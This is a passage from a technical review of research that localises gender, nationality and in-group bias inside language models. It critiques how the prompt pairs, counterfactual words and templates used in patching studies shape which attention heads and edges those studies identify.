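|---|---|---|
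| Top five from name prompts | −0.145 | +0.067 |
| The two shared heads | −0.085 | +0.052 |
| Top five from stated-gender prompts | −0.051 | +0.117 |

Removing the five heads from the name prompts lowered the model's performance on those prompts and slightly raised it on the others. Even the two shared heads had opposite effects in the two conditions. If this result held up, it would mean that a head can appear in both localisations but affect the model's predictions differently in each.

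In the last row, removing the heads found on the stated-gender prompts improved the predictions on those prompts, so ablation did not confirm that the model relies on them there. Their patching scores were also very close together, between −0.563 and −0.525, and with 20 prompts their order could easily change. This makes the overlap of two heads less reliable, since only the other list passed the ablation test.

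The effects on the name prompts were small in absolute terms. The average logit difference fell from 0.107 to −0.038, so the probability of the right pronoun, relative to the wrong one, fell from about 53% to 49%. The numbers for the stated-gender prompts are not fully consistent. The student reports an average logit difference of 0.574 before ablation, but the ablation results imply a starting value of about 0.29.

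The differences between the prompt pairs could by themselves explain why patching finds different heads. For the name prompts, the counterfactual swaps the two names, so both sentences mention a woman and a man, and only their roles change. Patching should then find heads that track who did the giving. For the stated-gender prompts, the counterfactual swaps the names and also changes "female" to "male", so patching can find heads that respond to this word. The stated-gender sentences are also longer, with a clause between the subject and the verb. The student concludes that GPT-2 uses different pathways for implicit and explicit gender. The experiment is compatible with this, but it has so few prompts and so many differences between the conditions that it is closer to a pilot study than a confirmation.

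### "As expected, Afghan people are so"

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, tested the effect of wording more directly. They studied GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2, a model from Meta with about seven billion parameters, and ranked edges by edge attribution patching. For each of two biases, they used two templates:

- Nationality: "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so", with 224 nationalities.
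- Gender: "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised", with 320 professions.

They took the model's ten most probable next tokens for each prompt. For nationality, they used a sentiment classifier to decide whether each token made the sentence positive or negative. For gender, they compared the tokens with lists of male and female words. In the main experiments, the score was the total probability of the positive or male tokens, and the counterfactual replaced the nationality with "Emirati" or the profession with "broadcaster". They had seen little or no bias in the models' predictions for these two words.

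The templates that were closer in meaning did not share more of their most important edges. Chandna and colleagues describe the overlap between the two nationality templates' edges as minimal, although the templates mean almost the same thing. The overlap was substantial for the two gender templates, which describe opposite events.

They also list the three strongest edges for most conditions, and the contrast is weaker among these edges. The table below shows how many of the three edges the two templates share.

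| Model and subset | Nationality templates | Gender templates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, positive or male | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-2 Small, negative or female | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-2 Large, positive or male | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-2 Large, negative or female | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In the GPT-2 models, the nationality templates share 8 of 12 top edges, and the gender templates share 10 of 12. The disagreement between the nationality templates must therefore be mostly among lower-ranked edges. For Llama-2, the paper lists only gender edges, and all of the top three are the same.

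The top-ranked edges, however, are not very informative about bias. In GPT-2 Large, the edge from the last MLP layer to the output ranks first in all eight lists, for nationality as well as gender. Much of what the model predicts passes through this edge, so a search for almost any behaviour might rank it highly. The overlap between two localisations can therefore depend on how many edges researchers include, because a short list may consist mainly of edges that the model uses for almost any behaviour.

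### Why the nationality edges may have changed

The two nationality templates are close in meaning for a human reader, but they produced quite different predictions in the GPT-2 models. For each template, Chandna and colleagues used the model's own predictions to divide the nationalities into a positive and a negative subset. Adding "As expected" increased the positive subset from 92 nationalities to 141 in GPT-2 Small and reduced it from 139 to 69 in GPT-2 Large. At least 49 nationalities in the small model and at least 70 in the large one therefore switched subsets.

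So comparing the "positive" edges for the two templates also means comparing different nationalities. For gender, the subsets hardly changed size. The male subset had 293 professions with the first template and 291 with the second in GPT-2 Small, and 290 and 274 in GPT-2 Large. The gender edges may have been more stable simply because the models' behaviour was more stable.

Llama-2 provides a check on this explanation because its positive subset contained 216 nationalities with either template. Chandna and colleagues report low overlap between nationality templates as a general observation. If the overlap is also low for Llama-2, differences between the subsets can't be the whole reason.

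The form of the sentences differs too. The two gender templates differ by only two words, and both put the profession right after "The". In the nationality templates, the nationality comes first in one prompt and after "As expected," in the other. GPT-2 tokenizes a word differently at the very start of a text than after a space, often splitting it into more tokens at the start. Adding "As expected," should lengthen a prompt by three tokens. In the average lengths that Chandna and colleagues report, the Llama-2 prompts do grow by about three tokens, but the GPT-2 prompts grow by only about two. The nationality therefore seems to take up fewer tokens in the longer prompt, so the GPT-2 models receive a different input even for the word that the two templates share.

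The experiment thus changed the sentence's form when testing nationality bias but its meaning when testing gender bias, so its results don't show whether nationality bias is less stable than gender bias or whether edges are more sensitive to form than to meaning. Two more templates would help separate these explanations. One would put "As expected," before the sentence about the doctor, and the other would change the meaning of the nationality sentence while keeping its structure.

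Within a single template, the positive and negative subsets shared many of their top edges, although by construction they contain different nationalities or professions. This also suggests that edges vary less between groups of people than between wordings, at least for nationality.

Chandna and colleagues found little or no overlap between the edges for nationality bias and those for gender bias, and a second localisation method gave similar results. They take this as evidence that different biases use largely separate circuits. But the nationality and gender searches used different sentences, replacement words and scores, and each of these can change which edges are found even when the bias is the same. Overlap was also low between the two nationality templates, which test a single type of bias.

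### Neutral words and nonsense words

Chandna and colleagues also compared two kinds of counterfactual, one using the neutral words "Emirati" and "broadcaster" and the other using the nonsense words "abc" and "xyz". They ran edge attribution patching with each, kept only the edges it selected, and measured how far the bias score moved from that of the full model. A small change means the selected edges reproduce the full model's score well.

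They describe the differences between the two kinds of counterfactual as minimal, which the numbers support only in part. With the score that they used later, these were some of the gaps:

| Model and subset | Nonsense word | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, positive nationalities | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| GPT-2 Small, negative nationalities | 0.006 | 0.038 |
| GPT-2 Small, male professions | 0.152 | 0.042 |
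| Llama-2, positive nationalities | 0.234 | 0.207 |
| Llama-2, female professions | 0.840 | 0.129 |

The two words give similar gaps for positive nationalities, but in the other three rows one gap is three to seven times the other. For Llama-2's male professions, the reported gaps are 1.334 and 1.059. A difference between two total probabilities can't be larger than 1, so the paper may have rescaled these values.

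A more basic problem is that the gap doesn't show which edges the search selected. Suppose two edges carry the same information about gender. A search with "xyz" might keep one of them and a search with "broadcaster" the other. The two circuits would then reproduce the bias score equally well, despite containing different edges. Chandna and colleagues compared the lists of edges for different templates but not for the two replacement words, which they would have needed to do to find out whether the word changes the localisation. They used the neutral words in all other experiments, so they tested the templates with only one replacement word per bias.

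*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) leaves the same question open. It studies "us versus them" bias, the tendency of models to continue sentences about "we" more positively than sentences about "they". A typical prompt is "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". One counterfactual prompt replaces "liberals" with "abc", and the other keeps "liberals" but changes "We" to "They".

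The argument from the two-headed model implies that these counterfactuals should lead to different edges, because the first pair differs in the identity of the group and the second in whether the speaker belongs to it. Prama and colleagues claim that the important edges are unstable across counterfactuals, but the table they cite for this compares how well circuits of 30 edges reproduce the bias score. With their preferred score, the gaps for sentences about "we" are fairly similar, at 0.168 for "abc" and 0.181 for "They" in GPT-2 Small, and 0.142 and 0.155 in Llama-2.

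This similarity is also weak evidence that the circuits are the same, because neither reproduces the behaviour well, and two circuits can easily differ from the full model by the same amount for different reasons. In GPT-2 Small, the gap of 0.168 is 61% of the full score of 0.277. In GPT-2 Large, the gap for "abc" is 86% of the full score.

### "We" and "they"

Prama and colleagues did compare lists of edges for another change in wording. They ran the search once on prompts about "we" and once on the matching prompts about "they". In both searches, the counterfactual replaced the identity with "abc". The dataset combined 165 identities with four templates to make 660 prompts. They then counted how many of the 300 strongest edges the two searches shared.

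| Model | Shared edges among the top 300 | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 76% | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Large | 69% | 0.53 |
| Llama-2 7B | 51% | 0.34 |
| Llama-3 8B | 33% | 0.20 |

(The Jaccard indices can be calculated from the percentages.) Two random sets of edges would be expected to share less than 1% of their edges in every model. The two localisations are therefore clearly related, but in Llama-3, two thirds of the edges on one list are missing from the other after "we" is changed to "they" or "us" to "them".

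The comparison is better controlled than most because it kept the identities, templates, replacement word and method the same. But Prama and colleagues regard positivity towards one's own group and negativity towards others as two distinct parts of the bias. If so, we would expect the edges to differ, and the result is weaker evidence that different wordings of one bias lead to different edges. They also pooled the four templates, which range from "We are so" to "We deserve", so the study doesn't show whether each template would give the same edges.

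The overlap falls from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models may separate "we" and "they" more, but the four models also differ in architecture, training data and tokenizer, and Prama and colleagues warn against reading the trend as a general law. Still, the trend suggests that findings of stability in GPT-2 Small, the model used in most of the gender studies, may not carry over to larger models.

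### The same models in two studies

Chandna and colleagues and Prama and colleagues used edge attribution patching on three of the same models. Both measured how positive or negative the next word was, and many of their prompts ended in "are so". They nevertheless found the important edges in different layers:

| Model | Nationality and gender (Chandna and colleagues) | "We" and "they" (Prama and colleagues) |
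|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | layers 2–6 | from about layer 4, most in layers 8–9 |
| GPT-2 Large | mainly layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 | from about layer 18, most near layer 25 |
| Llama-2 | layers 0–11 and 30–31 | layers 16–23, most near layer 20 |

In Llama-2 the two sets of layers don't overlap. This may be because nationality bias and group bias are in different places, or because the added sentence "Consider yourself liberals" moves the computation to other layers. But the studies also made different technical choices. One used a sentiment classifier and the other a list of words with happiness ratings. One inserted values from a neutral word in its main experiments, and the other inserted values from "abc". They also defined edges differently, so Chandna and colleagues count about 1.6 million in Llama-2 and Prama and colleagues about 540,000. As with the conflict over GPT-2's middle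 and late layers, we can't tell from the two papers how much of the difference comes from the prompts.

The list of top edges can also change when the prompts stay the same. Prama and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the test prompts, and repeated the search. In GPT-2 Small, 92% of the top edges for "we" stayed on the list. In Llama-2, only 2% did, compared with the 51% that "we" and "they" share in the original model. Chandna and colleagues also found noticeable changes after fine-tuning on Shakespeare, although by their account the bias had not changed. Because the top edges can change while a model's bias stays similar, low overlap between two datasets is not enough to show that they measure different biases.

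## Why are good contrasting prompts for bias hard to build?

The conflicting results for gender and nationality are hard to interpret mainly because the prompt pairs differed in several ways. Pairs with fewer differences would help, but they are harder to write for social bias than for most other behaviours that researchers try to locate in a model.

The two prompts in a good pair differ only in the attribute under study, and this difference changes what the model predicts. Such pairs are easy to build for verb agreement. Replacing "The key on the table" with "The keys on the table" changes only the number of the subject, and the correct verb changes from "is" to "are". Almost every English noun has a plural, so researchers can make thousands of these pairs and discard those on which the model picks the wrong verb.

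"The nurse said that" has no correct next pronoun, so researchers have to decide in advance which pronoun counts as the stereotype. English also has no word that means "nurse" without the association with women, so any replacement that removes the stereotype also changes something else, such as the occupation. The search may then find components that respond to that other change.

### What to put in place of "nurse"

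Chintam and colleagues chose "man" because they wanted the largest possible change in the pronoun, which makes the components behind it easier to detect. The change is large because "man" has a definitional gender. As in the two-headed model, a head that responds to definitional gender can then rank highest even if it has no effect when the prompt contains "nurse". The pair that gives the clearest signal is therefore a poor choice for isolating the stereotype.

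Replacing "nurse" with "carpenter" would compare two stereotypes, but nurses and carpenters differ in much more than their associated gender. Some of these differences should average out over many pairs of occupations, but others won't, because occupations with the same stereotype have other things in common. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a dataset for studying gender in language models, uses 20 male-stereotyped and 20 female-stereotyped occupations from earlier work. Nearly all the male ones involve machines, vehicles or building ("truck driver", "roofer", "crane operator"), and many of the female ones involve care, teaching or appearance ("nurse", "kindergarten teacher", "manicurist"). A component that distinguishes physical work from care would score well on such pairs. Whether it counts as part of the gender stereotype is partly a matter of definition, since the model may predict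 "she" because the work involves care.

### Words that only look neutral

A neutral word would avoid the opposite stereotype, but many attributes have no obvious neutral word. Chandna and colleagues chose "Emirati" and "broadcaster" because the models' output for these words looked neutral.

A neutral output can hide strong associations that cancel out. Suppose two heads, P and Q, add the following amounts to a score that is positive for favourable descriptions (the numbers are invented):

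| Nationality in the prompt | Head P | Head Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Emirati | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Although "Emirati" looks neutral, patching P from the run on "Emirati" into the run on "Afghan" raises the score by 2, while patching Q changes nothing. The search would therefore report P, which contributes nothing to the negative prediction about Afghans, and miss Q, which causes all of it. A word may also be neutral in one model or template but not in another, so researchers have to recheck it for each.

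Nonsense words such as "abc" carry fewer associations. But "Abc people are so" no longer mentions a nationality, so patching would also pick up components that recognise nationalities in general. For disability, the opposite of "the blind lawyer" is "the sighted lawyer", which people rarely write unless they are contrasting the two. Leaving out "blind" is more natural, but it makes the prompt shorter.

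### Token lengths and names

Length matters because patching usually copies a value from a position in one prompt to the same position in the other. If the prompts have different numbers of tokens, the value from "said" may end up at "that". Patching only the last word, as Chintam and colleagues did, largely avoids this, but a search over all positions needs prompts of equal length. No single replacement can match the length of both "Thai" and "Papua New Guinean", so a study of many nationalities has to adjust the prompts or use several replacements.

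The adjustment can introduce new differences. For stereotyped subjects, Veloso and Schütze normally insert a basic gender word such as "woman". If that word doesn't have as many tokens as the subject, they use another noun that does and is gendered by definition, such as "mother-in-law", "headmistress" or "businesswoman". The number of tokens in an occupation's name can therefore determine whether its counterfactual also introduces ideas of family or authority. Tokenizers tend to split rarer words into more tokens, so rare and common occupations may systematically receive different kinds of counterfactual.

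Names like "Mary" and "John" don't specify an occupation, but they suggest ethnicity, nationality and age as well as gender. Replacing "DeShawn" with "Megan" changes at least two of these, and replacing "Judy" with "Ryan" probably changes the person's apparent age. Veloso and Schütze use ten female and ten male names from an earlier study, all short and common in English. This keeps the pairs consistent, but we can't tell whether the components they find would respond in the same way to names from other communities, or to rare names that the model has seen less often.

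### Questions that English pronouns can't ask

The sentences about nurses work in English because most words for occupations don't mark gender, but the pronouns "he" and "she" do. In French, the word for nurse is either "infirmière" or "infirmier", which reveals the gender before the model reaches a pronoun. Finnish uses the same pronoun for women and men, so the model's choice of pronoun can't reveal a stereotype. Researchers need a different kind of prompt to study the same bias in these languages, so a difference in the components they find could come from the prompt rather than the language.

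Pairs of this kind also treat gender as binary, a limitation that Chintam and colleagues acknowledge. Veloso and Schütze restrict their analysis to two genders, partly because their models rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns. But rarely using "they" for a person may itself be a bias, and a score that compares only "he" with "she" can't detect it.

### Prompts that fail to bring out the bias

Even a carefully matched pair is of little use if the model doesn't show the stereotype. Veloso and Schütze found that Llama-3.1-8B gave "he" an average probability of 55% after male-stereotyped subjects, but gave "she" only 15% after female-stereotyped ones. After nouns that are gendered by definition, such as "brother" and "sister", the figures were 66% and 55%. The same templates thus bring out the male stereotype much more strongly than the female one, and an average over both may hide which one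 a component affects.

Veloso and Schütze also wrote prompts that ask for a name, a gendered noun or a stereotyped word, such as "Mary is a", with "nurse" as the expected answer. The average probability of the expected answer on these prompts never exceeded about 0.2%, because so many other words fit. They therefore based their main analysis on prompts that ask for a pronoun or a basic gender word such as "female".

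Offering the model a choice would raise these probabilities, but the answer can then depend on the order of the options. When the model Olmo was given "Usually, what gender (men or women) are doctors? They are typically", it gave "male" the highest probability. With "(women or men)" in the question, it gave "women" the highest. Veloso and Schütze dropped this format because the effect of order was so large.

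### Errors in published pairs

Many of these problems are present in datasets that researchers have used for years. In 2021, Blodgett and colleagues published an inventory of pitfalls in fairness benchmarks under the title *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022), in *French CrowS-Pairs*, encountered some of the same pitfalls when they translated the 1,508 pairs of CrowS-Pairs. One of them translated each sentence and another checked it, and they recorded three kinds of error in the English originals:

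| Error | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An extra difference in wording | 22 | "pretending like women are" / "acting like men are" |
| An extra difference that changes the meaning | 64 | "Women always get into situations" / "Men don't always get into situations" |
| Two different kinds of bias | 64 | "Bob was denied because he was poor" / "because he was white" |

Together, these errors affect at most 150 pairs, or about one in ten. The translators also changed names in 361 pairs, usually to adapt the sentence to French readers. These changes show how often CrowS-Pairs relies on names with particular cultural associations.

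Volunteers read translated sentences and chose the type of bias in each. Only half of their 2,599 judgements exactly matched the original category, and in another 18% the volunteer saw no relevant bias. Their agreement was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some disagreements concerned sentences that make sense mainly in the United States. Others were harder to resolve. For example, "Marie was scared of the spider and shrieked" fits a stereotype about women but could simply describe Marie. Verb agreement doesn't have this problem, because English speakers mostly agree on which verb is correct.

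Névéol and colleagues corrected the English pairs too, and Chintam and colleagues used the corrected version to measure bias after fine-tuning. The corrections barely changed the bias scores of the English models that Névéol and colleagues tested.

### Harmless changes in wording

A bias score still depends on a dataset's wording after its errors are corrected. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, rewrote two datasets in ways that shouldn't affect gender bias. One was Winogender, which they scored by how often a model links "he" and "she" to different people in otherwise identical sentences. In one sentence, an engineer tells a client that "he" must pay on time in future. They replaced "future" with "upcoming", called the engineer cruel, or added that the client had just returned from the beach.

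These changes were enough to change how the models ranked on bias. A model based on SpanBERT seemed less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but more biased when Selvam and colleagues put an adjective before the occupation or a clause after the other person.

The other dataset, BiasNLI, has about two million sentence pairs. A model reads "The doctor bought a bagel" and has to judge whether "The man bought a bagel" follows. The right answer is "neutral", because the first sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender. When Selvam and colleagues negated the verb in both sentences, one model's bias measure moved from 41.64 to 13.40, and it swapped ranks with a version of RoBERTa. (They call this a fall in bias, but they define the measure as the share of neutral answers, which should be higher for less biased models. The change is large either way.) They also drew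 100 random samples, each containing a tenth of the occupations. The scores of three of the models overlapped so much across these samples that their order often depended on the sample.

Seshadri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022). According to Selvam and colleagues, that study also varied templates without changing their meaning and covered a wider range of tasks.

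Both papers are about scores, so they don't show that the models used different components for the reworded sentences. But a component's indirect effect is a change in a bias score. If calling the engineer cruel changes how the model interprets "he", it may also change which components have the largest effects.

### Why a search suffers more than a score

A flawed pair can distort a search for components more than it distorts a bias score. Every pair in CrowS-Pairs counts equally towards the score, so if 4 pairs in 100 have an extra "don't" in one sentence, they can change the score by at most 4 percentage points.

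An indirect effect has no such limit. Suppose one head processes negation and has an effect of 5 on those 4 pairs and 0 on the other 96, while another carries the stereotype and has an effect of 0.1 on all 100. The negation head ranks first, with an average effect of 0.2 against 0.1. These effects are invented, but about 4% of the pairs in CrowS-Pairs do have a meaning-changing error of this kind. A dataset could therefore give nearly the right bias score and still make the wrong component rank first. So although the corrections by Névéol and colleagues hardly changed the models' scores, the original pairs may still mislead anyone who uses them to localise bias.

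Scattered errors are also easier to deal with than a flaw that every pair shares. In this example, ranking heads by their median effect would put the stereotype head first. But if every pair replaces an occupation with "man" or "woman", neither the median nor a larger dataset helps, because all the pairs contain the same unwanted difference.

Uneven coverage can also skew which components a search finds. StereoSet gives each sentence a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* criticises it for covering some attributes much more than others. A model that improves on the well-covered attributes can look fairer overall while remaining biased on gender or religion, which StereoSet covers less. A search over all of StereoSet would similarly favour components that affect bias on the attributes with the most sentences.

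### Templates or natural text

Templates make it easy to control what changes within a pair, but they cover only a small part of the language, and some are odd English. In Chandna and colleagues' gender sentences, the doctor "did a mistake", where most speakers would say "made". A component found with one template may respond to that template's wording, and adding more professions to the same sentence wouldn't reveal this.

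Natural text is more varied, but it is hard to turn into pairs. In "Mary called her husband before she left", replacing "Mary" with "John" leaves "her" and "she" in conflict with the name. Changing the pronouns too fixes this, but then the prompts differ in three places. To keep the couple's sexual orientation the same, the researcher may also need to change "husband" to "wife".

Much of the text is also unusable with GPT-style models, which predict each word only from the words before it. Veloso and Schütze tested their models on DiFair, an existing dataset of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit. They kept only the sentences in which the missing word comes last, which left 63 gender-neutral sentences and 49 with gender cues. DiFair also doesn't include an expected answer for each sentence, so they could compare the probabilities of male and female words but couldn't count stereotypical answers.

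Selvam and colleagues argue that researchers need sentences with a known structure to measure bias, but that this structure also makes the results brittle. They recommend more variety in grammar and meaning, and a range of uncertainty instead of a single score. For localisation, a reasonable compromise would be to keep each pair tightly controlled, vary the templates one property at a time, and report the components found for each template separately. Researchers could then check the results on natural sentences, since even a hundred may be enough to show that a component has no effect outside the templates.

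### Do stereotyped and definitional gender share components?

Replacing "nurse" with "man" would do less harm if the model processed the gender of both words with the same components. GKnow is suited to testing this because it combines different kinds of subject with different kinds of answer. The model has to complete both "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't" with a pronoun, and in another set of prompts it has to say whether the same subjects are male or female. Veloso and Schütze used 6,992 of the full dataset's 91,490 examples.

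They studied Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B with Hanna and colleagues' refinement of edge attribution patching, taking gradients at five points. For each set of prompts, they increased the number of edges in steps of 10,000 until the circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour. They then tested each circuit on the other sets. The faithfulness values for Llama were:

| Answer | Circuit found on | Tested on "sister" type | Tested on "nurse" type |
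|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "sister" type | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Pronoun | "nurse" type | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Gender word | "sister" type | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Gender word | "nurse" type | 0.83 | 0.80 |

A circuit for definitional gender thus reproduces most of the model's behaviour on stereotypes, and a circuit for stereotypes reproduces even more of its behaviour on definitional gender. The two circuits' edges have a Jaccard index of 0.46 for pronouns and 0.42 for gender words. Two random sets of 100,000 edges each would have an index below 0.04. The results for Olmo were similar, and Veloso and Schütze conclude that the two kinds of gender are "severely entangled".

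But the choice of prompt pairs may have caused part of the overlap. In both the "nurse" and "sister" types, the counterfactual contains a word with definitional gender, such as "man". When researchers test a circuit, they give every edge outside it the value from the counterfactual prompt. An edge that responds to "man" would bring a male signal into the run on "nurse", so the circuit has to include this edge to keep the signal out, even if the edge contributes nothing to the stereotype. Both searches can therefore select edges that respond to definitional gender.

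The type of answer made a larger difference than the type of gender. For stereotyped subjects, the circuits for pronouns and gender words had an index of only 0.11 in Llama and 0.23 in Olmo. Differences in circuit size may explain some of this, because a circuit that lies inside another ten times as large has an index of only 0.1. Still, pronoun circuits recovered on average about 85% of Llama's behaviour on pronoun prompts but only 46% on prompts that ask for a gender word. Many of the shared edges may therefore help produce particular answers, such as "he" and "she", and have little to do with how the model recognises the gender of "nurse" or "sister".

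The results for neurons don't depend on a counterfactual word. Veloso and Schütze scored each neuron by gradually raising its value from zero to its normal value on stereotyped prompts whose expected answer is a gender word. They then set the 50 highest-scoring neurons to zero and measured the expected answer's share of the total probability of three candidates: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word.

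| Model and prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotyped | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| Llama, definitional | 91.5% | 79.9% |
| Olmo, stereotyped | 63.7% | 56.3% |
| Olmo, definitional | 90.1% | 82.8% |

Removing the neurons identified using stereotyped prompts also damaged the models' knowledge that a sister is female, while removing random neurons had no significant effect. If the models had been tested only on stereotyped prompts, removing the identified neurons would have looked like a successful reduction in bias. Removing only the neurons specific to the stereotyped prompts wasn't enough to change the models' final predictions.

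This is better evidence for shared components than the circuits provide, but it too may mostly reflect how the model produces its answer. On stereotyped prompts in Llama, the neutral word's share rose from 3.4% to 29.2%, while the opposite gender's share fell from 28.9% to 23.8%. Many of the removed neurons may promote gendered words whatever the reason for predicting them. Comparing a search on pairs such as "nurse" and "carpenter" with one on pairs such as "sister" and "brother" would at least keep definitional gender out of the stereotyped pairs. To separate recognising gender from producing the answer, researchers would also have to patch at the subject's position, before the model has to choose between "he" and "she".

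## Can a "bias head" be tracking the prompt instead of the bias?

The searches described so far compare prompts that researchers have matched by hand. Researchers can instead ask a chatbot questions that invite prejudice, let it answer freely, sort the answers into fair and unfair ones, and look for attention heads that are more active in the unfair answers. This method doesn't require a neutral counterpart for a word like "nurse". But the two groups of answers may also differ in length or come from different prompts, and a head that responds to one of these differences will look like a bias head.

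### Direct answers and step-by-step answers

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, developed a method of this kind called DiffHeads. They asked eight chatbots questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. One version of the prompt told the chatbot to answer directly without reasoning, and the other told it to think step by step. Another language model judged an answer fair if the chatbot declined to choose or gave a fair explanation, and unfair if the chatbot picked a group or wrote something prejudiced. On average, 51.8% of direct answers were unfair, against 9.4% of step-by-step answers, and every chatbot gave unfair answers more often when answering directly.

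Han and colleagues suspected that a few heads in the last layer produce the stereotyped answers and stay mostly inactive during step-by-step reasoning. To find such heads, they gave each head a score for each answer:

score = average over the answer's tokens of max(0, head's output · r)²

Here r is the average vector of the answer's first few tokens, and the dot product is large when two vectors point in the same direction. A head therefore scores highly if it pushes the model towards those tokens. DiffHeads selects the heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones, and sets their output to zero while the model answers new questions.

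Han and colleagues tested this on 2,516 questions about race, gender, occupation, religion, age and culture. These are the shares of unfair direct answers:

| Model and dialogue | Original | Random heads removed | DiffHeads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one turn | 57.9% | 68.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, one turn | 31.7% | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two turns | 47.5% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, two turns | 83.1% | 85.3% | 53.6% |

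The models lost some general ability. Llama's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.1% on mathematics and from 58.8% to 52.1% on general knowledge, and Qwen's fell by about two points on each.

If these results hold, the selected heads do affect how often the judge calls an answer unfair. The evidence that they are dormant during step-by-step reasoning is weaker. In a preliminary test on Qwen, removing heads linked to unfair answers changed the unfairness rate by up to 18 points with direct prompts and up to 60 with step-by-step prompts. Dormant heads should have a smaller effect with step-by-step prompts. Han and colleagues also measured only the absolute size of the change, and they describe it as an increase in unfairness, although removing a source of bias should reduce unfairness.

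### The length of the answer

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026), a single-author preprint, audits DiffHeads on the same two models and easily reproduces the difference in behaviour. With a role-play persona that makes biased answers more common, Qwen gave unfair answers to 80.0% of the direct prompts and 22.5% of the step-by-step prompts, and Llama to 77.8% and 16.7%. These percentages exclude answers that Alam could not classify.

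The fair answers were also longer, because picking a group takes a few words while declining usually comes with an explanation. In Qwen, unfair answers averaged 34.5 tokens and fair ones 104.8. Alam therefore made two maps of all of a model's heads. The fairness map showed how much higher each head scored on unfair answers than on fair ones. The length map used the same scores but compared long answers with short ones, ignoring the fairness labels.

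The two maps had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. The correlations are negative because the unfair answers are the short ones. Of the ten heads that ranked highest for unfairness, nine in Qwen and eight in Llama were among the ten whose scores fell most in long answers.

Noise can't explain this, because fairness maps from two halves of the data agreed closely, and the agreement disappeared when Alam shuffled the labels. Scoring only the first 12 tokens of every answer also made little difference. Alam reports that the link with length grew stronger with a milder persona, but this is true only for direct answers alone, where the correlation went from −0.725 to −0.970. With both kinds of answer included, it weakened from −0.950 to −0.828. Still, all the checks supported the conclusion that the "bias heads" were heads that are more active in short answers.

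### Long unfair answers and short fair ones

The conclusion was wrong, or at least far too simple. The data contained few long unfair answers and few short fair ones, so no analysis of it could separate length from fairness. Alam produced the missing kinds of answer by asking the same 60 questions with two new instructions. A "verbose" prompt told the model to state its choice and then explain it in detail, and a "terse" prompt told it to answer in one short sentence. Neither mentioned fairness or social groups. Alam kept the ten heads selected earlier and measured their score on the answers to all four prompts. (The numbers of classified answers match those for Qwen, so this experiment seems to cover only that model.)

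Across all four prompts together, the score still had a correlation of −0.758 with length. Within each prompt, the picture was different:

| Prompt | Correlation with "unfair" label | Correlation with length | Classified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.725 | −0.025 | 60 |
| Verbose | 0.387 | −0.277 | 60 |
| Direct | 0.780 | −0.679 | 60 |
| Step by step | 0.615 | 0.224 | 40 |

If one prompt produces short answers and high scores while another produces long answers and low scores, length and score will be correlated across the whole dataset even if they are unrelated within each prompt. But the correlation with the label is positive for all four prompts.

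The terse answers averaged 10 tokens, and their length explained 1% of the variance in the score. That figure alone doesn't show that the score is independent of length, because lengths that vary so little can't explain much variance. But the score still differed clearly between fair and unfair terse answers (Alam also gives this correlation as 0.690, perhaps from a different calculation), and length can't explain that difference because all of these answers were short.

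The choice among the four prompts explained about 64% of the variance in the score, compared with 43% for answer length alone and 27% for the label alone. The prompts' effects also didn't follow answer length. The terse prompt, which produced the shortest answers, and the step-by-step prompt, which produced the longest at about 384 tokens, were both associated with higher scores. The verbose prompt, which produced answers of about 165 tokens, was associated with lower scores.

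Part of the 64% overlaps with the other explanations, because the prompt also affects how long an answer is and whether the model picks a group. Adding the prompt to length and label raised the explained variance from 52% to 78%, so about 26% of the variance comes from something about the prompts that neither captures. It could be the wording, the position of the instruction or the format of the answer, which all changed together.

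Before the experiment, Alam predicted that the score would follow length and that its link with the label would disappear, but the link did not disappear. A correlation can thus show that a localisation is confounded, meaning that the heads may have been selected for something other than bias. To identify that other factor, researchers have to change the prompts so that the possible causes no longer occur together. More correlations on the same data don't help, because the possible causes still occur together in it.

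The prompt may also affect which heads a search finds. When Alam made separate fairness maps from Qwen's direct and step-by-step answers, the correlation between the maps was only 0.29 to 0.49, even after correcting for noise. This estimate is rough because it relies on only nine unfair step-by-step answers.

### Naming a group

Since the score followed the label within every prompt, one might conclude that the heads respond to bias after all. The terse answers show why this doesn't follow. An answer that picks a group has to name it, while a short refusal such as "not determined by gender" needn't name anyone. The 60 terse answers divide as follows:

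| | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The usual measure of association for two yes/no variables is phi, which is 1 if they always agree:

phi = (47 × 12 − 0 × 1) / √(47 × 13 × 48 × 12) ≈ 0.95

A head that helps write words like "men" and a head that carries a stereotype would look almost identical in these data, because only one answer in 60 distinguishes them. Length and whether the answer names a group explain 53.4% of the variance in the score. Length and the label explain 55.0%, and all three explain 55.8%, so the label adds only 2.4 percentage points to what length and group naming already explain.

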